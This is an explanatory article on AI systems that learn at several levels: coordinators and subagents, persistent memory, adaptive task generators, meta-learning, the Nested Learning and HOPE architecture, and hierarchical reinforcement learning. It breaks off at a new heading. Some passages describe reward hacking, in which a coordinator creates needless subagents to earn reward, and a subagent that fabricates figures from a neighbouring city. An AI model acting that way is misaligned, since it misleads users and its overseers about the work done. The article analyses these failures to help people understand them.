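# Learning at several levels: when subagents, agents and environments each adapt their own goals

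## What does it mean for a system to learn at several levels?

A system learns at several levels when two or more parts of it adapt at the same time, each to its own feedback. In a firm, for example, clerks get better at their work, managers change how they divide it, and customers change what they order once they see what the firm delivers. Some AI systems now learn at several levels too. In AI research, an agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Developers often build agents from large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They may put several smaller agents inside a larger one, let the larger agent keep notes between jobs, and train it on exercises that another program writes. Each of these parts can improve by its own measure without the whole system improving.

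### A research assistant

A user asks an imaginary research assistant which European cities made their buses free, and whether car traffic fell afterwards. A coordinating model splits the question into pieces and writes a brief for each. A searching subagent searches the web for each brief and reports back, and a writing subagent turns the reports into an answer. A subagent is a part of a system that we can usefully describe as pursuing its own goal. After each job, the assistant notes in its memory what worked, for instance that council minutes were more reliable than newspapers. During training, its questions come from a task generator, a separate model that adapts to the assistant's results. The generator is part of the assistant's environment, which means everything that supplies an agent's inputs, tasks and rewards, including people.

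| Component | What changes | How fast | On what feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Its weights (the numbers inside the model that fix its behaviour); within a job, its plan | Weights over weeks of training, the plan within minutes | Whether the final answer is right; the reports that come back |
| Searching subagent | Its weights; within a job, its next query | As for the coordinator | A share of the credit for the final answer; the search results |
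| Writing subagent | Nothing that outlasts the draft, because the developers froze its weights | Never | None |
| Memory | Notes in plain text | Once per job | The user's reaction |
| Task generator | Its weights | Between rounds of training | How many of the assistant's attempts succeed |

Each row has a counterpart in a published system, though none of these systems has all five. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans, sends out subagents to search in parallel, and passes their findings to another agent that adds citations. Its memory stores the plan for the current job so that the plan isn't lost when the working text grows too long for the model, but it does not collect lessons. *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, a survey by Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), includes memories that do. It sorts systems by what adapts and where the signal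 comes from, and counts both memories and subagents as tools that can adapt around an unchanging agent. The frozen writer follows *Kimi K2.5* (2026), in which the Kimi Team trained a coordinator while keeping its subagents fixed, and treated the subagents' reports as part of the coordinator's environment.

The generator comes from *Dr. Zero*, by Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026). It writes a question, the learner tries it *n* times, and *k* attempts succeed. Leaving aside a bonus for correct format, the generator's reward is (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1) if *k* is strictly between 0 and *n*, and 0 otherwise. With five attempts, the reward is 1 for one success, 0.75 for two, 0.25 for four, and 0 for none or five. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the expected reward for five attempts is 1.25 × [(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁵]. It peaks at about 0.67 when the learner answers correctly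 about one time in three, and falls to about 0.12 when the learner is right nine times in ten. So the generator moves to other questions as the learner masters one kind, and the learner's score on the generator's questions becomes a poor measure of its progress. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026), which describes a similar system, reports that the learner's reward fell late in training, partly because the questions had become harder.

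### How training changes a model

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. The searching subagent's policy determines how likely it is to open a page, try another query or stop. A reward is a number that scores a situation or an outcome. Reinforcement learning runs a policy, scores what happens, and makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

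A reward is usually "high" only in comparison with other rewards. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) run a research system several times on the same question, subtract the average reward of those runs from each run's reward, and divide by the standard deviation. If two runs out of four give the right answer, the correct runs score +1 and the others −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every run scores 0 and the system learns nothing from the question. Yue and colleagues train their learner on the same kind of comparison, which is a good reason to give the generator no reward when the learner's attempts all succeed or all fail.

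The usual method for changing the weights is gradient descent. It computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower some measure of error, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats with new examples. If the error measures how badly the system predicts the next word, this produces a language model. Developers can also use gradient descent for reinforcement learning by basing the error measure on rewards.

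Rewards cannot express everything a person might want. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) point out that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and that rewards have meaning only through the ranking of policies they produce. They also restate a 2021 proof that the standard kind of reward, which depends only on the latest situation and not on the history, cannot express some sets of acceptable policies. Suppose that developers did train the writing subagent, for a client who accepts British spelling throughout or American spelling throughout but no mixture, and that each of two passages is rewarded separately. British spelling must earn more on the second passage if all-British text is to beat a switch to American halfway, but American spelling must earn more on that same passage if all-American text is to beat a switch to British. Separate rewards cannot meet both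 requirements, although a reward based on the whole text could. A designer can therefore fail to state the aim before any learning has begun.

### Objective, goal and values

A component's objective is the quantity that a learning process adjusts it to increase or decrease. Its goal is the outcome its behaviour steers towards, whether or not that outcome matches the objective. Developers can read an objective off their training code, but to find a goal they have to watch what the component does when circumstances change. Psychologists do this with rats by letting a rat learn the way to water in a maze and then moving the water. As Abel and Ho explain, a rat that soon stops running to the old spot shows evidence of a goal, while one that keeps going there may have only a habit. The same test can be used on the searching subagent. A developer could tell it that a statistics site it often uses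 has stopped updating. If it still opens that site first, it has a habit, but if it looks elsewhere, its behaviour steers towards current figures.

The Kimi Team's coordinator shows how the goal a system learns can differ from its training objective. A coordinator rewarded only for right answers can settle into doing all the work alone, so the team also rewarded it for creating subagents. It can then learn to create many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. The team class this as reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted. The designers wanted good answers sooner, the objective was a weighted sum of rewards, and the goal in the bad case was a large number of subagents. To counter this, the team also rewarded finished subtasks and gradually reduced the weight of both extra rewards to zero during training. Reducing the weights looks like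 the more important measure, since a coordinator could also earn the reward for finished subtasks by creating trivial ones.

Values are the lasting preferences that give rise to an agent's goals in particular situations. An assistant that consistently prefers accuracy might look for traffic counts on Monday and for reasons to distrust them on Tuesday, changing its goals but keeping the same values. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hierarchy in people and organisations, where day-to-day goals serve larger ones and the "ideals" at the top are the reason for pursuing the rest.

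A component can meet its objective perfectly and still miss the values of the people it serves. Developers often derive the reward from human ratings, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a conflict in reducing many people's desires to a single function. If half the raters of the research assistant like short answers and half want every caveat, the assistant may learn to write compromise answers that score well on average but suit neither group.

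### Nesting by speed and nesting by composition

"Level" has two meanings in this subject. In the first, nesting by speed, a level is a set of components that adapt at the same rate, and a slow learning process produces a fast one. Training, the outer loop, adjusts the coordinator's weights over weeks. The trained coordinator then adapts within a single job, which is the inner loop. For example, after receiving three good reports based on council minutes, it requests minutes in its next brief. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its current input without a change to its weights. The adaptation is lost when the job ends.

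The memory runs at a speed between the two. It changes once per job and the change persists, yet no weight moves. Such edits can matter a good deal. Anthropic had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description, and later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. (Nested Learning, a recent proposal, treats even a single model as a set of loops that run at different speeds.)

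In nesting by composition, an agent is made up of other agents. The searching and writing subagents, for example, are parts of the assistant. A level is a set of components at the same place in the part-whole hierarchy.

The order of speeds is separate from the order of composition, though the two are easy to confuse because "inner loop" suggests something inside an agent and a part sounds quicker than the whole. The coordinator's in-context learning is fast, but the whole model does it, and we can explain it without finding a smaller agent within the model. Nor does a part have to learn fast. In the system of Wu and colleagues, the coordinator and subagents are one set of weights under different instructions, and a single update changes them all, so both levels of composition train at the same speed. In *Kimi K2.5* the order of speeds is reversed, because the subagents stay fixed while the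 coordinator above them learns.

### Parts whose goals the whole can set

A whole can set the goals of some of its parts but not others. Chin and colleagues use "entity" for anything that can set goals, such as a person, a company or possibly an AI, and "system" for whatever an entity uses to reach them. In a delivery company, a truck's brakes are a subsystem, and the company can have them adjusted as it likes. The driver is a sub-entity with goals of his own, which the company cannot change at will. It can only shape his surroundings with rules and incentives, and incentives can have unintended results. If the company pays a bonus for every barcode that a driver scans at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the codes and keep the parcels. The driver's goals don't all have to match the company's. He may also want to learn the guitar, which doesn't matter to the company as long as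 he practises in his own time.

A subagent in software often looks like the brakes. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system with up to sixteen subagents, the surrounding program replaces a subagent's role, tools and instructions at every assignment, so the same running process is a web searcher at one moment and a reviewer at the next. Instructions are only one source of a goal, though. If training has left the searching subagent with a tendency to stop at the first plausible page, the coordinator can forbid this in every brief and still find that it happens. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI as an entity once its behaviour is goal-directed enough, whether or not it is conscious. On that test the line between subsystem and sub-entity is a matter of degree, and it also depends on who is doing the setting: the developers can retrain the searching subagent, whereas the coordinator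 can only brief it. (Research on hierarchical agency asks whether parts with goals of their own can still add up to one agent.)

### Three ways in which a goal can change

Sometimes someone rewrites the goal, as when the user adds that she meant trams as well as buses and the coordinator sends out new briefs. Chin and colleagues consider the ability to reset goals a requirement for being in control at all, because a company that cannot replace a delivery plan when a road closes will fail at its larger purpose. However, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites benchmarks in which agents with high overall success recovered badly or slowly after the objective changed mid-conversation.

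Learning can also change a goal without any instruction. Suppose the assistant's memory fills up with notes saying that users react better to short answers. The assistant starts to leave out caveats, and its behaviour now steers towards short answers over accurate ones. How long such a change lasts depends on which loop it happened in. A change in context ends with the job, a note stays until someone deletes it, and a change in the weights stays until further training removes it.

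In the remaining case, the component doesn't change, but a new situation reveals that its goal was never the intended one. The generator gets no reward for questions that the assistant fails on every attempt, so nearly all the assistant's training questions have answers that it can find. On these questions, a searching subagent that aims for "a passage that looks like an answer" scores as well as one that aims for the truth. When a user then asks about a city that never published traffic counts, the subagent returns figures for a neighbouring city. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues more generally that a search for good solutions keeps whatever did well on the examples it checked, so the goal of what it finds has to be helpful on those examples but may differ from the intended goal everywhere else. The argument is about mesa-optimizers, which are learned components that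 themselves search for options that score well on some internal objective, but the searching subagent could make this mistake without being one.

All three can look the same to the user, who sees only that the assistant did something she did not want. Developers can check the record of instructions to see whether anyone rewrote the goal. If nobody did, they can give the new case to a copy of the assistant from before the problem, with its old weights and memory. If the copy makes the same mistake, the assistant had the wrong goal all along. Otherwise, the result suggests that learning changed the goal after the copy was saved.

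Failures within one long job fit this scheme less well. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two. The goal may be missing from the text the model sees later in the job, or it may still be there but the model no longer interprets it correctly, so the assistant keeps collecting traffic counts for the wrong city. Repeating the instruction should fix the first failure but may do little for the second. An apparent failure may also be good judgement, as when an assistant drops a line of search because new evidence has made it pointless. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* finds several proposed measures of goal drift but no accepted criterion for distinguishing it from reasonable adaptation.

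## How can one model contain several learners?

The imaginary research assistant has several learners because its developers joined several programs together. A single neural network can also contain several learners, nested by how fast they learn rather than by composition. The fast learner can have a different objective from the slow one, so it can improve by its own measure while the model's answers get worse, as a few lines of arithmetic can show.

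### Learning to learn in two loops

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a procedure with two loops. The inner loop takes one task and adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the error on it. The outer loop adjusts Φ, which stands for whatever the inner loop takes as given, such as its starting point or its step size. If θ(T, Φ) stands for the parameters that the inner loop reaches on task T, the two objectives are:

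- Inner loop: reduce error_T(θ) for one task T, with Φ held fixed.
- Outer loop: change Φ to reduce the average of error_T(θ(T, Φ)) over many tasks T.

In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017, Φ is the set of weights the inner loop starts from. For example, a model might have a single weight θ and two equally common tasks. The first task's error is ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and the second's is (θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 10. The inner loop makes one gradient step of size 0.5. On the first task the gradient is θ, so the step halves the weight. On the second it is 2(θ − 10), so the step sets the weight to 10 from any starting point.

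A developer who ignored the inner loop and minimised the average error directly would choose a weight of about 6.67. MAML sets the weight to 0, because after one step of adaptation only the first task's error depends on the starting weight. Before adaptation, the average error is 50 at a weight of 0 and about 17 at 6.67. After one step, it is 0 for the model that started at 0 and about 2.8 for the one that started at 6.67. The outer loop minimises only the error left after the inner loop has run, so it can produce a model that does badly until it adapts.

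RL², a method from 2016, puts the fast learner in the model's activity rather than its weights. Its agent is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Suppose each task gives the agent a new pair of slot machines, one of which pays more often. At every pull, the network receives its previous choice and what it won. The weights stay fixed within a task, so whatever the agent learns about the two machines has to be in the state. The outer loop uses ordinary reinforcement learning to adjust the weights, based on total winnings over many pairs. The agent has to identify the better machine to win much, so training favours weights that make the network try both machines early and then keep to the better one.

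In MAML the developer writes the inner learning rule, but in RL² nobody does, so a researcher has to infer the inner objective from the agent's behavior.

### How one attention step learns

Language models combine the two cases, because developers write the formula for the fast learner but seldom think of it as learning. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Most are transformers, networks that alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately.

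From each token's vector x, an attention layer computes a key k = W_k x, a value v = W_v x and a query q = W_q x. The key works like a label on a drawer, the value like the contents, and the query like the label someone looks up. Linear attention, a simplified version, keeps everything in one matrix M. For each token it makes the update

M(t) = M(t−1) + v kᵀ

and returns M(t) q. Here v kᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is v_i k_j.

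Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, follow earlier work in deriving this update as one step of gradient descent:

1. Take as the inner objective L(M) = −⟨M k, v⟩, where the brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. It is low when M k, which is what the memory returns for this key, is large and points the same way as v.
2. Written out, L(M) is minus the sum of v_i M_ij k_j over all *i* and *j*.
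3. Changing the single entry M_ij therefore changes L at the rate −v_i k_j, so the whole gradient is −v kᵀ.
4. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts the gradient, which gives M + v kᵀ.

Suppose M starts at zero, and the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 1). After the update, M has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and looking up (1, 0) returns (2, 1), as it should. The second token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 5). Its update adds (0, 0) and (3, 4) to those rows, making them (2, 0) and (4, 4). The inner objective for the second token falls from −3 to −28, a large improvement. But looking up the first key now returns (2, 4) instead of (2, 1), because the keys overlap and writing the second value changed what M returns for the first key.

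Ordinary training is the outer loop. It adjusts W_k, W_v and W_q over a whole corpus to predict the next token better, while the inner loop changes M at every token and starts afresh with each text. If this kind of damage leads to bad predictions, training can change W_k until the second token's key is (0, 1). The rows of M then become (2, 0) and (1, 5), and both lookups return exactly the right value. The outer loop has improved the inner loop's results without changing its rule, by changing the data it learns from.

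A designer can also choose a different inner objective, such as the squared error ½‖M k − v‖² used by the delta rule. Its gradient is (M k − v)kᵀ, so each update corrects only the difference between what the memory returns and what it should return. With the original overlapping keys and a step size of 1, the memory returns the second value exactly, but returns (1.28, 3.64) for the first. With overlapping keys and one step per token, the memory will always lose some information, but the objective affects what it loses.

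Researchers described such systems decades before anyone built a large language model. Hinton and Plaut wrote about "fast weights" in 1987, and in 1992 Schmidhuber proposed a slow network that programs the weights of a fast one. Schlag and colleagues showed in 2021 that linear attention is equivalent to a system of this kind.

### Levels in Nested Learning

Behrouz and colleagues extend the two loops to any number. They take one update on one data point as the unit of time, and define a component's update frequency as the number of times it changes per unit. Component A counts as faster than component B if its frequency is higher. It also counts as faster if the frequencies are equal but the system needs A's current state to compute B's. Components with the same frequency share a level if neither depends on the other in this way. (In the paper's numbering, the highest level is the slowest.)

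The second condition matters for momentum, a common addition to gradient descent. Plain gradient descent uses only the latest gradient, while an optimizer with momentum keeps a running total of past gradients and moves the weights by that total. Both the total and the weights change once per step, but the optimizer needs the new total to compute the new weights. The total therefore belongs to the faster level, where "faster" here means earlier in the calculation.

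A nested system is an ordered set of such levels, each containing one or more optimization problems. Each problem has its own objective, context (the data it learns from) and set of feasible parameters, and updates its parameters by gradient descent. In linear attention, the fast problem's objective is −⟨M k, v⟩, its context is the keys and values of the current text, and its feasible parameters are all matrices of the right size. The slow problem's objective is the next-token error, its context is the training corpus, and its parameters are the projection weights.

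The definition leaves open how the problems affect one another. Behrouz and colleagues describe several routes, with no claim that the list is complete:

| Route between levels | What passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with parameters | The fast level's current weights enter the output | Linear attention, whose output M q combines the fast matrix with a query from slow weights |
| Direct, without parameters | The stored context enters the output | Standard attention, which looks back at every earlier token |
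| Backpropagation | One flow of gradients adjusts both levels, at different frequencies | Some memories with several speeds |
| Initialization | The slow level supplies the starting weights | MAML |
| Generation | One level produces the other's weights or its data | A network that outputs another network's weights; a model whose gradients are the optimizer's data |

Standard attention does not fit the original definition because it takes no gradient step. It compares the query with every stored key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. Behrouz and colleagues therefore also count components that solve their problem directly. For example, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the values (2, 1) and (0, 5), attention returns (1.5, 2), the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the two values. This is correct, but the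 test is weak because every weighted average, including an average of exam marks, solves a least-squares problem.

The paper uses this scheme to describe a model's initial training as in-context learning with the whole corpus as the context, and in-context learning as a direct consequence of having several levels. It adds that the fast level performs poorly if the slow one is badly trained. Both descriptions are hard to refute because the definitions are wide enough to make them true, so a better test of the theory is whether it leads to better models.

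### A memory with several speeds

When a standard transformer is in use, its attention responds to every token, while its MLPs, which hold much of what the model learned in training, do not change. Behrouz and colleagues derive from their theory a continuum memory system that fills in the range between these extremes. It replaces one MLP with a chain of several, each with its own update interval. An MLP with an interval of 512 tokens adds up its error gradients over 512 tokens and then changes once. If three MLPs have intervals of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, they change eight, four and two times over a text of 4,096 tokens. Few MLPs are due for an update at any moment, which limits the computation needed.

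The argument for this design is that a slower block may still hold what an update to a fast block erases. In some versions, training also links the starting weights of all the blocks, which the paper suggests can return forgotten knowledge to the fast block. Unlike the memory matrix in linear attention, these blocks can all learn from the same objective, such as the next-token error. They differ in how much text each update covers, so conflict between them would come from their different stretches of data rather than from different aims.

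HOPE, the architecture that Behrouz and colleagues built to test their ideas, puts a self-modifying module in front of this memory. The module is a version of Titans, an earlier design whose memory gives priority to surprising input. In linear attention the projections that produce keys and values stay fixed while the model reads. In HOPE, small networks produce the keys, the values, the step size η and a retention factor α, and these networks change as the text goes by. Each of them also turns the current value v into a training target v̂ for itself, using its own current state. For a memory that is a single matrix, the update has the form

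M(t) = M(t−1)(αI − η k kᵀ) − η × (gradient of the squared error between M k and v̂)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The first term fades the old contents, most strongly whatever the memory holds under the current key, and the second moves the memory towards its target.

A learner that produces its own targets could eliminate its error by producing targets it already meets, but it would then learn nothing useful. The slow outer training loop guards against this by selecting every network's starting state according to how well the whole model predicts text, and a module with worthless targets would make those predictions worse. The module is therefore "self-modifying" only in a limited sense, since it changes its targets and its pace of learning within an update rule that its designers wrote and from a starting point that the outer loop selected.

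### What HOPE achieves

Behrouz and colleagues trained HOPE and the models they compared it with from scratch at two sizes, about 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table gives each model's average accuracy on eight tests of language and common-sense reasoning, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as hard to predict.

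| Model | Accuracy, 760M | Accuracy, 1.3B | Perplexity, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ (an improved transformer) | 50.11% | 53.38% | 17.92 |
| Samba (attention combined with a recurrent network) | 51.46% | 54.46% | 16.15 |
| Titans | 51.68% | 56.82% | 15.60 |
| HOPE | 52.28% | 58.04% | 14.39 |

The lead over Titans is modest but grows with model size. The models tested are small by current standards, and the results don't show whether the lead would last at the scale of a commercial system.

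The transformer is still well ahead of HOPE on exact recall. In one test of retrieving facts from a text, it scored 67.3 against HOPE's 41.9. In another, which hides several labelled items in 16,000 tokens of text, it scored 61.4 against 14.8. One would expect this gap, since HOPE compresses the text into a memory of fixed size and attention keeps all of it. A version called Hope-Attention keeps standard attention and replaces only the MLPs with the continuum memory. At 16,000 tokens, it beat the transformer on five of six retrieval tests, but by more than four points on only one.

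HOPE tracks a changing state better than transformers do. In a test that includes judging whether a string contains an even or odd number of some symbol, HOPE scored 100%, while the transformer scored under 50% and fell to 0% on longer strings. LSTMs, recurrent networks from the 1990s, also scored 100%, but unlike them, HOPE can be trained in parallel, which makes large models practical.

Behrouz and colleagues tested continual learning, which means learning that persists as new material arrives, on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They turned the models' MLPs into blocks with different update intervals and trained the models on a further 15 billion tokens. They then taught the models sets of categories one after another, such as 77 kinds of question that bank customers ask. The converted models were more accurate on all three datasets than the same Llama models with ordinary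 in-context learning. They also outperformed two established methods, one that protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks and one that relies on a separate learner outside the model.

In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, from material in their input. Ordinary in-context learning worked when a model was given one language at a time, but scores fell sharply when it was given both in sequence. Each added memory level reduced this drop, and a model with three added levels almost matched the scores of ordinary in-context learning on each language separately. These Llama-based models kept their standard attention, so the result supports the continuum memory but provides little evidence about the self-modifying module.

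Evidence for that module comes from removing one part of HOPE at a time. The full model had an average perplexity of 12.24 and a reasoning accuracy of 58.1%. Without the continuum memory, the figures were 13.04 and 57.3%, and with fixed weights for producing values, they were 13.90 and 55.1%. The paper concludes that every component helps, but the evidence is mixed for the weights that produce queries, because fixing them reduced accuracy to 57.4% but also lowered perplexity slightly, to 12.19.

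The strength of the claims depends on which text one reads. On Google's research blog, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, present the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns new ones. The paper itself concludes that forgetting is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room. The arithmetic with two overlapping keys supports the more cautious version. (A model that goes on changing in use also raises safety questions of its own.)

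Independent checks are few and small. *HOPE*, by the pseudonymous programmer smallhours19, reports a working version with 30.6 million parameters, trained on 0.3 billion bytes of text, that could recall an item from earlier in its input. According to smallhours19, no official code or weights exist, and the reproduction needed stabilising devices that the paper does not mention. The reproduction includes no rival architecture trained in the same way, so it confirms that the mechanism runs but not that it is better than the alternatives. A second programmer, kmccleary3301, also reproduces the update rules in *Nested Learning Reproduction*, but explicitly does not aim to match the paper's full-scale results.

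The later *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying module to images, also addresses stability. It adds a control on the step size and proves that the resulting updates cannot expand. Such a control can matter because of how HOPE trains in parallel. HOPE cuts a text into chunks and computes all the gradients in a chunk from the memory as it stood at the chunk's start. Suppose a memory uses the delta rule with a step size of 0.75 and receives the same key and value four times. If it updates after each token, every step leaves a quarter of the error, so the error shrinks quickly toward zero. If it computes all four corrections from the old state, they add up to three times the original error, which leaves an error twice as large in the opposite direction.

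### Do trained transformers run gradient descent?

The formula for linear attention implies that it can take a gradient step, but experiments are needed to tell whether training leads a transformer to use this ability to solve a learning problem. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) tested this on linear regression. Each task had a hidden rule, y = W x, drawn at random. The model received ten examples of x with the correct y, then had to predict y for a new x. Training adjusted the weights over a stream of new tasks, so the model could succeed only by working out each rule from its input.

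Two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a query of 3 are enough to check the idea behind the experiment by hand. Gradient descent starts with W = 0, where the gradient of half the mean squared error is −(1×2 + 2×4)/2 = −5. With a step size of 0.4, W becomes 2 and the prediction is 2×3 = 6. Linear attention multiplies the query by each example's x to get the weights 3 and 6, then applies them to the values 2 and 4, which gives 3×2 + 6×4 = 30. Scaling this by 0.4/2 gives 6 again, so the layer makes the same prediction as the fitted model without storing W.

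A single trained layer of linear attention had the same error as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. A different method could still have produced similar predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues ran further tests. After correcting for scale, they averaged the trained weights with weights they had built by hand to perform a gradient step, and the averaged weights worked just as well. They also gave the layer inputs from a wider range than in training. Gradient descent fails on these inputs because its step size is now wrong. For instance, if both examples above double to (2, 4) and (4, 8), the same step moves W to 8, though the right answer is still 2. The trained layer failed in the same way, which is stronger evidence than matching gradient descent on easy cases, since many methods would get those right.

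The match is looser in more realistic models. Transformers with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They resembled a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps to correct for directions in which the error surface is steeper. To match a model with five layers, the researchers had to tune two numbers for every layer, and a simple correction was no longer enough to make averaging the trained and constructed weights work. Models also matched the constructed solution less well when they used softmax, which standard attention uses to turn comparisons into attention weights. When x and y arrived as separate tokens, as they would in text, a model with two layers matched one gradient step, and its first layer seemed to copy each pair into a single token. Von Oswald and colleagues limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems,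 and expect them to explain only part of in-context learning.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves the claim in its title for one layer of linear self-attention. This explains why training finds the gradient step, but makes the finding less surprising, because such a simple layer has few better options. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the construction to models that predict each next element of a sequence from the earlier ones. It also describes a different way to use many layers, in which most of them rescale the data so that a single gradient step at the end gives the exact least-squares answer. A deep transformer that fits its examples well might therefore be taking many small steps or preparing the data for one good step, and its predictions alone may not reveal which.

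Behrouz and colleagues give another account of standard attention, in which the layer computes a weighted average directly and takes no gradient step. The evidence supports the claim that transformers can learn to do gradient descent internally, but it does not establish that a large language model does this when it picks up a user's preferences from a conversation.

### From an inner objective to a goal

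The memory in linear attention has an objective but shows no sign of a goal. Its objective is local, to return a particular value for a particular key, where both are vectors inside the model. It chooses no actions, and it stores each value whether or not doing so helps the model. In the example with overlapping keys, protecting the first value would have been sensible, but the update damaged it. By the test with the rat and the moved water, this looks like a habit. Slow training, rather than the memory itself, later changed the keys to avoid the damage.

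It can even be unclear which objective an update serves. The objective −⟨M k, v⟩ has no minimum, since doubling M makes a negative value twice as low, so the memory has no end state to reach. If the memory starts at zero, adding up v kᵀ over a text gives the same matrix as one gradient step on the total squared error. The same update therefore fits two objectives, and only further steps can distinguish them. Repeated steps on the first objective would keep adding the same amount, while steps on the second would shrink as the error shrinks. When von Oswald and colleagues applied their trained layer repeatedly, with a slightly reduced step, the error fell just as it did under repeated gradient descent on the squared error. This identifies an objective for their model, but only that of fitting ten examples.

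The number of levels in a model also doesn't determine how many goals it has. In a footnote, Behrouz and colleagues explain that "two-level" describes their optimization procedure, whereas in classical multi-level optimization the problems themselves form a hierarchy. A government that sets a tax while allowing for how firms will respond faces a classical problem, because the firms' best response is part of the government's own problem. MAML comes close to this, since the result of the inner loop appears inside the outer objective. Gradient descent with momentum also has two levels in Nested Learning, but it is not close to the classical case because it is one method for reducing one error, and the running total of gradients has no goal of its own.

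Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers. The label is defensible because a gradient step is a very short search among possible linear rules. But a model can contain a mesa-optimizer in this sense without having preferences about anything outside its own predictions.

The slot-machine agent is a better candidate for a fast learner with a goal, even though nobody wrote down its inner objective. Its feedback is reward and its outputs are actions, so a researcher can test it by switching the machines' odds halfway through a task. If the agent changes machines after it starts losing, its behaviour steers towards winning. If it keeps playing the same machine, it may have learned only to explore for a few pulls and then repeat its choice. Training on machines whose odds never change within a task would reward both kinds of agent equally.

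## How does an agent set goals for its subagents?

When an agent consists of other agents, one part can set a goal for another, whereas nobody wrote down an objective for the slot-machine agent's fast learner. Hierarchical reinforcement learning studies how to train systems made of several agents. Usually, a higher-level component called the manager sets a subgoal, and a lower-level component called the worker acts to reach it. This is nesting by composition, although the manager typically also decides less often than the worker acts.

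A hierarchy can make a long task easier to learn. A robot that earns a reward only for leaving a building may need a thousand correct movements, which it will hardly ever produce by chance. A manager that chooses which doors the robot goes through may need only five correct choices. *TAG* (Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues, 2025) lists better exploration among the advantages of hierarchies, along with easier credit assignment, which means working out which decisions led to a result.

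### Workers that earn rewards for obeying

Dayan and Hinton described an early version in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), using a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on down to single squares, with managers at every scale. A manager can order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search the current region for the goal.

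The system follows two rules. Information hiding means that each manager sees the maze only at the scale of its own decisions. Reward hiding means that a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its command, whether or not the command was a good one. Only the top manager receives the environment's reward, and every other level receives its reward from the level above. The worker can't change the reward rule, which the designers fix, or the command, which its manager chooses.

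Suppose the research assistant worked this way, and the coordinator asked for council minutes from Tallinn when the answer depended on a traffic survey. The searching subagent would earn its full reward for fetching the minutes, and nothing if it ignored the request and found the survey instead. This rule lets the subagent learn to fetch minutes reliably while the coordinator is still learning when to ask for them, but it gives the subagent no reason to correct a bad command.

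### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed a different design, in which the manager chooses among longer actions called options. An option has a set of situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each situation. An option for leaving a room could start anywhere in the room, head for the door and stop there.

The manager learns an option's value from everything that happens while it runs. If the option takes *k* steps and ends in situation s′, the manager's estimate moves towards

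r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k V(s′)

where the r's are the rewards along the way, V(s′) is the estimated value of the situation at the end, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Say that leaving the room takes three steps that cost 1 each, the doorway is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The option is then worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58.

In the original framework, the manager receives the environment's reward, and the options can be ready-made. A designer who wants to train an option separately can give it its own reward, such as a bonus for reaching a door. *The Option-Critic Architecture*, by Bacon, Harb and Precup (2017), removed the need for such bonuses by training the options' policies and stopping rules on the environment's reward too. No level then sets a reward for another.

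Options trained this way tend to shrink until each lasts a single step, which leaves the manager making every decision. Training compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again. If the current option is worth 9.9 and the best one 10, stopping gains 0.1, so stopping becomes more likely. As long as the manager picks the best option, continuing is never worth more than choosing again, and when they are worth the same, small errors in the estimates favour stopping.

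The usual remedy is to penalize switching between options. With a penalty of 0.2, the option in the example continues. But if the penalty is too high, switching is never worthwhile, and one option grows to cover the whole task. The reward alone doesn't rule out either extreme, because a single policy without any hierarchy may be able to solve the task just as well.

### Subgoals that the manager learns to set

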